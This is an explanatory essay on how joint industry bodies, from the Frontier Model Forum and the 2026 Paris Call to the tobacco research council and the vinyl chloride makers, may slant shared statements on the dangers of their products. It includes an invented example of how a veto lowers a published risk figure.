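# Joint industry bodies, their shared statements on AI safety, and the incentive to understate harm

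## What joint industry bodies are and why their statements may lean

A joint industry body is an organisation that competing companies set up, pay for and govern so that it can act or speak for them together. Such bodies fund research, write standards, meet officials and issue statements about the dangers of what their members sell. Tobacco, chemical, oil and nuclear companies all formed them in the twentieth century. AI companies now do the same, and anyone trying to find out in late 2026 how dangerous the most capable AI systems are will soon come across these:

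- the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time;
- the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*;
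- the White House accord of 2026, another joint text that AI companies have signed;
- the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which ten AI companies signed alongside six governments, all of them listed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*;
- the appeal of 2 December 2026 in which eight technology companies urged a faster move to encryption that resists quantum computers, published as OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

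Outsiders rely on such texts because they can see little for themselves. In *From Principles to Rules*, which advises governments on how to regulate frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A reader may contest these assumptions, but if they hold, the people who know most about the risk also have reasons to slant their account of it. The public record of risk (the studies, incident reports, ratings and testimony from which everyone else judges a product) then depends heavily on what those people choose to release.

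### Types of body and their legal forms

A trade association is a joint industry body whose legal purpose is to advance its members' common business interest. US tax law uses the older name "business league" and exempts these associations from income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code. The IRS, the US tax authority, requires a league to work for better business conditions across a whole line of business, so a club of firms that all market one brand does not qualify. The eCFR's *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade*, which is the regulation itself, also excludes an association that gives investors information to help them invest soundly, because this furthers no common business interest. Although the rule does not concern safety, it is a fair guide to a league's purpose. A league may inform the public, but it holds its exemption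 because it serves an industry.

An industry-funded research institute uses company money to fund or conduct studies. It may take the same form as a trade association, or it may be a charity under section 501(c)(3). The IRS requires a charity to exist exclusively for exempt purposes, which include scientific work and testing for public safety, and not to operate for the benefit of private interests. Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for the US Congress, compares the limits on each form's political activity, and the IRS notes that the forms also differ in what they must report about their donors.

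| | Business league, 501(c)(6) | Charity, 501(c)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The common business interest of an industry | Charitable, scientific, educational and similar aims |
| Lobbying (attempts to influence legislation) | Unlimited, if it serves the league's purpose | Only as an insubstantial part of its activities |
| Election campaigns | Permitted, unless they become the main activity | Forbidden |
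| Names of large donors | In the league's own books; generally no duty to report them to the IRS | Reported to the IRS; generally not public |

The limit on a charity's lobbying is looser than it sounds. For most charities, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of their activities, a standard with no fixed threshold. A charity may instead elect a numerical test, which lets it spend a share of its budget on lobbying free of tax. The share is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its expenditure, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. Research mostly falls outside the limit, since Chung lists nonpartisan analysis and study among the activities that may not count as lobbying. An institute can therefore keep its charitable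 status while its studies circulate in every legislature that is considering a rule on its funders' products.

Tax status also doesn't settle whether the funders pick the topics or read the drafts. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates how little can be inferred from it. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(6) body that provides public benefits and does not lobby. The law would let it lobby without limit. It doesn't lobby because of its own policy, which could be changed by its board of representatives from the member companies.

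A self-regulatory body writes rules for an industry and applies them to its own members. The planned Standards Authority would be one. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms police their own trade. Unlike other joint industry bodies, a self-regulatory body claims some power to inspect or penalise its members, and its statements that they are safe ought to rest on that power.

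Several companies can agree on an ad hoc joint statement and publish it without forming an organisation. The encryption appeal is two sentences long and contains no estimate of how large or near the danger is. Such a text has no staff, charter or archive behind it, so an outsider has nobody to ask how the wording came about.

One organisation can fit several of these types at once. The Frontier Model Forum is legally a trade association, but the mandates in its *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* include supporting standards, advancing independent research and sharing information with government and academia. It makes more sense to ask what a body is doing in a given statement than what type it is.

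### Why a joint statement may understate a danger

Liability is the most concrete reason these statements may understate harm. When a company describes a known danger in its product, it gives useful evidence to anyone the product later injures, because negligence cases depend largely on what a company knew, or ought to have known, and when. A joint statement extends this risk to every member, since a sentence drafted by one worried member becomes evidence of what all of them knew. The lawyers of the least worried member therefore have good reason to remove it.

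The prospect of regulation creates a similar incentive. Officials who hear from an industry that a risk is high will find it awkward to do nothing, and new rules cost companies money. When officials know little about a problem, the industry's description of it also tends to set the terms of the rules. When the Forum launched, Fortune (2023) raised this worry with an interviewee, Fagan. He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for making sure that industry input did not produce lax policies virtually co-written by the companies that stood to gain. If he is right, that responsibility falls on the party with the least information.

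Members also share a reputation, because few people can tell one chemical plant from another, or one AI developer's safety practices from its rival's. An accident at one company therefore hurts them all. This gives members a reason to make careless companies operate more safely, but also a reason to keep accidents out of the news, which is usually cheaper. A body with no power over its members can only try to keep accidents out of the news.

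Competition law also restrains what joint bodies say, for reasons that have little to do with hiding anything. US antitrust law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) reviews the areas that safety cooperation might touch, which are limits on output, price fixing, the division of markets and the exchange of competitively sensitive information. He argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter companies, even where the fear is ill-founded. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. A joint body can safely write "We are concerned about this risk", but "This risk is high enough that we will all stop training larger models until we have solved it" looks like an agreement to restrict output. A bland statement may therefore come from a cautious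 competition lawyer rather than a wish to mislead, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Why it may overstate one

The same companies can also gain from alarm. Strict rules cost a large company a smaller share of its budget than they cost a start-up, so an established group may welcome a burden that its rivals can hardly bear. Some people in the industry worry that the planned Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry and shut competitors, above all developers of open models, out of setting the standards, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The Authority does not exist yet, so this worry is untested. Nor does it depend on bad faith, since a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still notice that the remedy suits it.

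Companies can also benefit from raising alarm when they sell the remedy. The signatories of the encryption appeal said they were helping organisations and governments to make the change, and some of them sell the cloud and network services on which it has to happen. Their warning may still be true, but the reader should take this interest into account, as with a manufacturer who offers reassurance.

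Candour can also win trust from customers, officials or investors. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged governments to impose stricter rules on frontier AI and announced that his company would delay training its next frontier model until January. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent that day. One day's price cannot show what investors were responding to, and Amodei spoke for one company, not for a joint body. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that sounding worried always hurts a company. It also matters that the rules he asked for would bind Anthropic's competitors too: compulsory risk assessments, outside audits that could block a release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor.

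Joint statements have an advantage over statements by individual companies. Felstead describes competition between AI developers as a possible race to the bottom, and cites earlier work by Askell and colleagues that treats it as a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. A company that admits a danger alone may lose customers to rivals who keep quiet. If all of them admit it on the same day, none is put at a disadvantage, so a joint body can make honesty less risky for its members.

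So whether a statement overstates or understates harm has to be settled case by case, by looking at the evidence. Both pressures can act on the same statement, since members may emphasize a danger they can charge others to fix while playing down one for which a court could make them pay damages.

### An invented example with six members

When every member must consent to a statement, it can understate the risk even if nobody has a motive to deceive. Suppose a joint industry body has six members, and each has privately and honestly estimated the chance of a serious incident over some agreed period. The estimates are 2, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, with a mean of 12.5 per cent and a median of 9 per cent.

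The members want to publish a sentence of the form "we put the chance of a serious incident at x per cent". Each will approve any figure up to its own estimate and refuse any higher one, since it does not want to endorse a greater danger than it believes in. If every member holds a veto, x can be no higher than 2, the estimate of the least worried member. The published figure is therefore the highest that every member will sign, which is usually lower than most members believe. Here five of the six think the true figure is above 2 per cent, which is less than a sixth of the mean of all six estimates.

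The figure changes under other voting rules. If k members must approve a text, the highest figure it can include is the k-th highest estimate among all members.

| Approvals needed | Highest figure the text can carry |
|---|---|
| All six | 2 per cent |
| Five | 5 per cent |
| Four, a majority | 8 per cent |
| Three, if a tie is enough | 10 per cent |

Majority vote therefore quadruples the published figure and brings it close to the median, though no member's beliefs have changed. The figure is still below the mean, which the two most worried members pull upwards. If those two have studied the problem most closely, a majority statement still leaves out what they know.

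Published dissents deal with that better. The body could adopt 8 per cent by majority and allow any member to print its own figure underneath. The headline figure would not change, but if the members at both ends dissented, readers would learn that the estimates run from 2 to 30 per cent. Knowing that the best-informed companies disagree fifteenfold may well be more useful to a regulator than any single number. But a dissenter would face the liability and the lost customers alone, so a right of dissent in the bylaws may go unused for years.

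When a statement needs unanimous support, the worried members can block it too. The member at 30 per cent might refuse to sign any figure below 20 because it thinks a low number would lull the public, while the member at 2 per cent still refuses anything above 2. No number would satisfy both, so the body could either stay silent or drop the number and write that serious incidents are possible and that its members take them seriously. All six members could sign that, but so could six companies that all put the chance at 2 per cent, or six that all put it at 30, so the statement gives no information about the size of the risk.

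Texts with many signatories often keep to claims that all of them can accept. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Optimists and pessimists can agree on both points. This wording doesn't show that anyone threatened a veto, since governments habitually write this way. The Call also has firmer parts. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies committed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. It remains unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA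 thinks the Call is too weak.

Membership matters as much as the voting rule. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. In the invented body, if the member whose estimate is 2 per cent leaves, the unanimous text can rise to 5. If the members at 20 and 30 leave instead, the text stays at 2 and outsiders see no change, though the average estimate of the remaining members has dropped to 6.25. A strong joint statement may therefore mean only that reluctant companies stayed away, and a mild one can stay the same even after every alarmed member has left.

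The lowest estimate in the example may be correct, in which case the veto has produced an accurate text by luck. The example also assumes that all six members gave honest estimates. If fear of lawsuits had led each of them to halve its estimate before the meeting, the unanimous figure would have been 1 per cent, so the incentives described earlier add to the effect of the veto. Readers can safely conclude from a unanimous "2 per cent" only that no member refused to go as high as 2 in public. That figure is a floor, and it is a mistake to read it as the industry's best guess.

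### Five questions for every case

The example depends on who had to agree and what they knew, facts that a joint statement rarely discloses. The following sections apply the same five questions to cases that differ in product, decade and legal form.

1. Who pays? Money from the companies under study is the usual arrangement and does not by itself discredit a finding. It matters more whether one member supplies most of the budget, and whether a member can withhold its share after a result it dislikes. US tax filings help little here, since they generally do not tell the public which company gave what.

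2. Who chooses what is studied? Every study that a body publishes can be sound while the programme as a whole misleads, if the members steer money towards questions whose answers cannot hurt them. The thing to look for is a research agenda that people outside the industry set, or at least one that they can add to.

3. Who can block publication? This is the veto of the invented example, applied to research as well as to statements. Blocking may take the form of a delay, a request for one more review or a contract that makes the data confidential. A scientist with a written right to publish is in a different position from one who needs the sponsor's approval.

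4. Who can see the raw data? Without them, outsiders can check a conclusion only against other conclusions. Members may share a good deal with each other and very little with anyone else. Felstead notes that very few details are public about how the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information, and an arrangement of that kind could make the members safer while it leaves the public record of risk as thin as before.

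5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? To fail is to fall short of the body's own standards. To break ranks is to tell the public something that the other members would rather keep quiet. A body that expels or penalises members for failing has given its assurances some weight, particularly if there is an outside backstop, meaning a regulator, insurer or court that can act when self-regulation does not. If a member risks more by speaking out than by failing, the body's silence about a danger is no evidence that the danger is small.

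## The tobacco industry's research council, 1953 to 1998

In December 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to the public's growing fear that smoking causes lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the evidence for this link to a 1939 paper by the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, and to a 1950 article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* that confirmed the association. By late 1953 researchers had also produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, and the press had reported the results widely.

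The companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in early 1964 and funded studies until the late 1990s. Few joint industry bodies have left so full a record, because lawsuits and leaks eventually revealed what members had written in private. Outsiders can therefore compare the industry's shared statements with what its members believed at the time.

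### The meeting and the Frank Statement

The five companies were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's ruling in a fraud case that the US government later brought against the industry. Together they hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton. They also agreed from the beginning that none of them would suggest to the public that "its product is less risky than others". No company would claim that a filter, toasting or a better choice of leaf made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what", a phrase from the firm's planning memorandum.

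A joint body can make it easier for its members to be candid about harm or to stay silent, and the cigarette companies used theirs to stay silent. Normally a company with a somewhat safer cigarette would advertise it, and each advertisement would remind smokers that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous. If the companies all agreed not to advertise this way, none would lose sales by keeping quiet. They later broke the agreement by selling low-tar brands as the healthier choice, but in 1954 it allowed them to take the same public position.

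John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry*, the strategy was to keep a controversy going by funding research and amplifying the scientists who doubted the link. Attacking medical research outright would have set the companies against doctors, while funding it let them ask for patience and look responsible.

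On 4 January 1954, fourteen sponsors published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a page in the archive of industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. Only half of the sponsors were cigarette companies. The others included tobacco growers' associations and auction warehouses, so the statement was also made on behalf of farmers and traders who had no laboratories or special knowledge of cancer.

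The tobacco companies were courteous towards the scientists in *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which PBS Frontline reproduces as *A Frank Statement*. They acknowledged that doctors "of professional standing" had carried out the experiments on mice, and said that no serious medical research should be lightly dismissed. They added that cancer researchers did not regard the experiments as conclusive. They called the mere suspicion that smoking caused serious disease "a matter of deep concern to us". They promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what individual companies already spent, and to set up a joint industry group for the purpose.

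The appeal judges describe the Frank Statement as the start of an "open question" position that the industry held for more than forty years. It combined three claims: that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that the subject needed more research. A careful scientist could have defended the first claim in 1954. The second was an assurance of safety, which could not be justified while the question was unsettled. The third is true of almost any subject at any time, which made it the most durable. The companies never had to say what result would satisfy them, so they could use each new finding as a reason to fund another study.

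*Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition at the University of Alabama by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes the council's work as a strategy of endless research in place of action. Besides the cigarette companies, it blames governments, universities, foundations and health organisations, which in its account grew dependent on research money and put off acting on what they already knew.

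### How the Council worked

The plan depended on scientists the public would trust. Outside researchers on the Council's Scientific Advisory Board rated grant applications. Some members came from the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, and one in the early 1980s was the president of the Michigan Cancer Foundation. These details come from *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, sworn testimony in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia by the Council's last scientific director, who appeared for the companies. McAllister had studied and taught biochemistry and had never worked for a tobacco company.

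A board of directors oversaw the scientists, and for many years each cigarette manufacturer sent two representatives to it. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. The outside scientists had real discretion over individual grants, but the companies governed the organisation.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that in 1954 the Committee hired Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, as its associate scientific director. The paper argues that this put him in a position to pass on the sugar industry's methods. It is plausible that he did, but the appointment shows only that he had the opportunity.

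The Council had no laboratory and instead gave grants to researchers at medical schools, hospitals and research institutes. It awarded the first grants in the summer of 1954, and the first papers appeared a year later. The Council also gave fellowships to medical and graduate students from 1955 to 1969, placed contracts with commercial laboratories in the 1970s and early 1980s, and supported junior faculty from 1992. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that the industry disclosed over $300 million of research funding in about forty years, or roughly $7.5 million a year. That total comes from the industry itself, and the companies had a reason to publicise it because heavy spending suggested that they were working hard to find the truth.

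One dispute at the trial was how much of this work concerned the dangers of smoking. McAllister spends about fifty pages of his testimony on it, including answers to critics who questioned the work's relevance and a passage on areas of research that were said to be off limits. The Council supported conferences on how cancers and diseased arteries develop. These are legitimate scientific subjects, but scientists can study how a cell becomes malignant without estimating how many smokers will die. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* goes further, claiming that the industry promoted the body as a search for other reasons why smokers so often got lung cancer, but used it mainly to produce propaganda and gave the grants to friendly scientists. SourceWatch is an advocacy site and its entry is openly hostile, so this is better read as the critics' case than as a finding.

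From 1966 to 1990 the Council also administered money for what it called special projects, and the evidence against the industry is strongest for these. The Scientific Advisory Board judged applications to the ordinary programme, but for special projects lawyers proposed the researchers and the companies' own lawyers approved them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described dozens of leaked letters in which two of the industry's law firms, Shook, Hardy & Bacon and Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan, asked the cigarette companies' leading lawyers to approve such grants. In its proposed findings for the later trial, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that six cigarette manufacturers and the parent company of Philip Morris had all approved recommendations in this way.

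Lawyers took an interest in biological research because of litigation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit summarised trial evidence showing that special projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for use in court, and to support the industry's public statements. A researcher could therefore receive a grant, publish a paper and later testify for its funders. Unless the paper explained how the grant was awarded, a reader who saw the Council's name on it might assume that the scientific board had chosen the work.

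The last part of the mechanism was publicity. According to an archival history in SNAC, a catalogue of historical records, the companies created a second body, the Tobacco Institute, to take over public relations and leave the Council with science. But the Council also issued its own press releases and newsletters, which Judge Kessler examined alongside the Institute's advertisements and brochures in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The Institute ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train company representatives in the industry's common message. The industry could cite the Council's grants as proof that it was still looking for an answer, while telling the public in press statements that there was none yet.

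### What the companies said and what they knew

The trial record makes it possible to set public statements beside private knowledge.

| Period | In public | Inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 to 1964 | Nobody has proved that smoking causes lung cancer, and cigarettes do not injure health | The companies recognised the growing evidence that smoking causes serious harm |
| Late 1960s and 1970s | Low-tar brands are a healthier choice | Smokers of these brands inhale more deeply or smoke more, and so take in more tar than the advertised figure |
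| 1971 and 1974 | The Council exists to aid research and give the public factual information | Lorillard's research director writes that joint research has served public relations, politics and litigation |
| Over several decades | Nicotine is not addictive | Nicotine is addictive, and the companies design cigarettes to sustain the addiction |

The first row draws on Kessler's findings and the appeal court's summary of the Frank Statement, and the second and fourth rows draw on that court's account of the evidence. In the third row, the public text is the statement of purpose in the Council's certificate of incorporation, which McAllister read out in his testimony. The private text is from a research director's memo, which the Los Angeles Times quoted from the trial of a suit over a smoker's death. According to the memo, joint research programmes had been chosen for purposes such as "public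 relations, political relations, position for litigation". The director cannot speak for every company and may have been venting frustration, but he was a scientist describing the programme to colleagues and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

Kessler found that the evidence linking smoking to disease grew from 1953 but did not produce a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The industry's claim that the link was "not proven" was therefore partly true until 1964, but not afterwards. She nevertheless dated the joint campaign of denial to the 1950s, because the companies were publicly denying a link that they acknowledged in their own documents.

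Kessler found that the cigarette companies took a public position more reassuring than what they acknowledged in their own documents. The Council therefore differed from a body whose statements are weak because its least worried member holds a veto. In such a body, at least one member honestly believes the published estimate. A majority vote or a right of dissent would have done little to correct the companies' position, since they were not suppressing a disagreement among themselves.

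The table also shows why outsiders took so long to catch up. The appeal court noted evidence that, for some time, the companies understood the behaviour of low-tar smokers better than public health experts or regulators did. An official who relied on the advertised tar figures would have reached the wrong answer even after comparing brands carefully.

### The settlements and the Kessler ruling

State governments ended the Council before any federal court had ruled on it. In June 1997 its cigarette-company members agreed with a group of state attorneys general to support federal legislation that would have dissolved the Council, but Congress did not pass it. In May 1998 the companies settled a suit by the State of Minnesota and accepted a court order that the Council stop operating except to honour existing grants and defend itself in other lawsuits. It dissolved on 6 November 1998. Later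 that year the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with a larger group of states, which also required the dissolution of the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, a third joint body that funded work on second-hand smoke.

The Vermont Attorney General (2019) quotes George Finkle, a judge in Washington State, on the internal documents in a summary of that agreement. Finkle thought the documents, taken as a whole, provided evidence for the state's claim that the companies had used the Council to mislead the public, which is a weaker conclusion than a finding that they had.

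The finding came in a separate federal case. In 1999 the US government sued nine manufacturers and the two main joint bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which forbids people to run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. To prove fraud, the government had to show a scheme to deceive and mailings or broadcasts that furthered it. Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with testimony from 84 witnesses in person and 162 more in writing, and almost 14,000 exhibits.

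In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had falsely denied and minimised the harm of smoking for decades, and that their executives and lawyers had directed joint research, including the special projects and the preparation of witnesses. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), she recalled that the 2006 opinion contained over 4,000 findings of fact and rested on "overwhelming evidence".

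The penalties were mild by comparison. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that RICO did not allow the government to recover past profits, because remedies in such a case may only prevent future violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* therefore called the result a largely moral victory with only minor sanctions. It also reported Philip Morris's reply that neither the law nor the evidence supported the conspiracy ruling.

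In 2009 three appeal court judges upheld the manufacturers' liability, based on 108 of the 148 acts of mail and wire fraud that the government had originally listed. They also upheld most of the orders against future deception, but sent four points about the scope of the remedies back to the trial court. They did not retry the facts, because an appeal court must accept a trial judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

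The judges ordered the Council and the Tobacco Institute dismissed from the suit because both had already dissolved and an injunction could not prevent them from doing anything. They left in place the central findings about how the Council's members had used it.

Kessler also barred the companies from recreating the dissolved bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The paper examines how British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International still take part in scientific events.

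### The defence, and a test of it

The Council's defenders say that it paid independent scientists to do sound work and did not interfere. McAllister makes this case most fully in his testimony. He says that the researchers worked for their own universities and hospitals. He also says that the directors took no part in the scientific programme after he arrived in 1983 and, as far as he could tell, had almost never done so before. According to him, the Council published annual reports on its grants and sent them to every medical school in the country. He also discusses funded papers that reported links between smoking and disease, and the Surgeon General's citations of Council research.

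Much of this is credible. McAllister saw the programme from the inside for fifteen years, and a scientist with a university post is hard to silence. But his knowledge of the earlier decades is second-hand, and he was a paid consultant to the dissolved Council when he testified. He also conceded one exception. In 1978 the directors authorised the Council's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legally permitted activities, and for several years these lawyers reviewed some ordinary grant applications. He understood that they also represented one or more of the companies. The Council said it needed legal advice in such a hostile climate. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* (1998) quotes a press release saying this should "come as no surprise".

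Even if every grantee was honest and free to publish, the record could still mislead. Suppose a council funds 100 sound studies of the causes of lung cancer. Ninety look at heredity, viruses, air pollution and other possible causes, and ten look at smoking. Of the 90, 27 find a link, as do nine of the ten smoking studies.

| | Studies of other causes | Studies of smoking | Links found to other causes | Links found to smoking |
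|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's choice | 90 | 10 | 27 | 9 |
| An even split | 50 | 50 | 15 | 45 |

When the council chooses which questions to fund, a reader who counts papers will find three times as many that point away from smoking as towards it. If the money were divided evenly between the questions, the same scientists using the same methods would produce three times as many that point towards smoking. Nobody falsifies or holds back a result in either case. Only the choice of questions differs, and a reviewer who checked each paper for errors would never notice that.

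The appeal court upheld the ruling and accepted that a mailing can count as mail fraud even if nothing in it is false, as long as it furthers a fraudulent scheme. This can apply even if the grantees did nothing wrong, because what matters is the intent of the people running the scheme.

The example overstates the Council's power in one respect, because the Council was never the only funder. According to the Minnesota Daily, fourteen researchers at the University of Minnesota received just over $2.67 million from it between 1956 and 1998, while the university accepted $312 million in research grants in 1997 alone. A scientific consensus formed by 1964 despite the Council, so its effect on specialists was probably modest. The Council had more effect on smokers, jurors and legislators, who did not read the journals and heard mainly that research was continuing. It is very hard to say how many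 years the Council added to the delay in controlling smoking, because the companies were also advertising, lobbying and fighting in court.

The defence does not fit the special projects either. A right to publish protects a scientist who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, but lawyers who choose researchers partly as future witnesses can avoid most such conclusions in advance. The companies seem to have understood this. The appeal court described internal documents in which they treated second-hand smoke as a sensitive subject, because they had no objective science on their side and their own studies might turn out badly. They created the Center for Indoor Air Research to coordinate and fund work on the subject "with the appearance of independence". Later reviews of passive smoking make it possible to measure how closely authors' conclusions followed their funding.

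### The five questions

1. Who paid? The member companies did, through a budget that their representatives approved each year. The effect of this became visible in 1997. Once the companies had agreed to support the Council's dissolution, its chairman suspended new grants, although the legislation had not been passed and in the end never was.

2. Who chose what was studied? For ordinary grants the scientific board rated the proposals that researchers sent in, and the scientific director made the awards. For special projects the industry's lawyers chose. People outside the industry had a say over the quality of the work but could not redirect the programme as a whole.

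3. Who could block publication? The Council appears to have left its ordinary grantees free to publish. The companies kept much tighter control of research in their own laboratories. The trial evidence included suppressed and concealed studies, among them work on addiction, and documents that employees and lawyers had destroyed.

4. Who could see the raw data? Grantees held their own data, and outsiders could read their papers. Nobody outside could see what the companies knew from internal research until leaks and lawsuits exposed it. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first study based on industry documents to 1995, four decades after the Frank Statement. After the Minnesota settlement the Council sent about 341,000 pages to the US Food and Drug Administration, and it eventually put more than 1.6 million online. By then it had stopped funding research.

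5. What happened to a member that failed or broke ranks? The Council set no safety standard, so no member could fail one. The pact of 1953 did discourage the most natural way of breaking ranks, which was to advertise a safer cigarette. A company that did so would also have told every injured smoker's lawyer that it knew its other brands were dangerous. The outside backstop was the courts, and they took more than forty years to act.

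## Vinyl chloride: a shared finding withheld from regulators, 1972 to 1974

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in products such as water pipes and flooring. In the mid-1970s the United States produced more than 5 billion pounds of PVC a year, and its vinyl chloride and PVC plants employed about 6,500 workers, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975). The makers of vinyl chloride shared an alarming finding among themselves and promised each other not to disclose it, unlike the cigarette companies, which had used their joint council to keep a question open in public.

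The Manufacturing Chemists Association was the trade association of US chemical manufacturers. By 1973 about twenty companies were paying for its research programme on vinyl chloride. The association's *Minutes of Meeting Vinyl Chloride Research Coordinators* (1973) lists Dow, Goodrich, Goodyear, Shell, PPG, Ethyl and Uniroyal as attending, and Union Carbide also took part.

### Warnings before 1972

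In 1971 the US government adopted a workplace limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride in air, a figure the industry had used since the 1950s. Dow scientists had doubted it for years. In 1959 the Dow toxicologist V. K. Rowe wrote to his counterpart at Goodrich that 500 ppm would cause "rather appreciable injury" to anyone breathing it every working day, and asked him to keep this opinion confidential. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes the letter. Dow published its animal results in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm, but no other manufacturer followed.

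Later in the 1960s some PVC workers developed acroosteolysis, a painful disease that destroys the bones of the fingertips. The association paid the University of Michigan to study it. In a confidential draft in 1969, the researchers advised ventilating plants enough to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, reports that the association's Occupational Health Committee voted seven to three to reject the draft. The committee then unanimously accepted a version which said that the cause of the disease was unknown and that 50 ppm was merely an "index of adequate ventilation". Readers of the published paper could not have known that three members had voted to accept the earlier draft.

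### The Bologna experiments and the pledge

In May 1970 P. L. Viola, of a cancer institute in Rome, reported tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, sixty times the US limit. He had been trying to reproduce the finger disease, and said that his results had no implications for human health. Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, began a much larger set of experiments in July 1971 with support from the European producers Montedison, ICI, Solvay and Rhône-Progil. He tested doses down to 50 ppm. At 250 ppm his rats developed several cancers, including angiosarcoma of the liver, which affected at most 20 or 30 Americans a year.

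That dose was half the legal limit in American plants. It was slightly above the 200 ppm limit that a private body of industrial hygienists had recommended in August 1972, but that limit was not binding.

American companies learned in late 1971 that new European studies were under way, and asked to cooperate. According to the Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Vinyl Chloride Chronology*, which the association gave to the press in 1974, the Europeans offered to share their results if nobody outside a small technical group learned of them without their consent. They wanted to avoid speculation about unconfirmed findings and to control any release. In October 1972, the association's Kenneth Johnson told the group that members should feel "honor bound" to keep the information inside their own companies, and could not discuss it in the association's other meetings, such as those of the Occupational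 Health Committee (Johnson 1972, *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group*). The pledge therefore excluded the people in the association who were responsible for workers' health, though their committee had proposed the American research.

The American companies gave their pledge in December 1972, "with great reluctance" according to the association. A delegation visited Bologna on 17 January 1973 and reported to the group on 30 January that rats had developed kidney and liver tumours at 250 ppm, but not at 50 ppm. Soffritti and colleagues date the disclosure to a meeting in November 1972. The association says that by then its visitor to Europe had heard only that the results were surprising. Environmental Law Reporter also gives January. Whichever date is right, the companies knew of the liver tumours well before any of them briefed the government.

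On the day the delegation reported, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies workplace dangers, published a request for information on the hazards of 23 substances and physical agents, including vinyl chloride (Jones, 1977, *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production*, a NIOSH report).

### The meeting with NIOSH in July 1973

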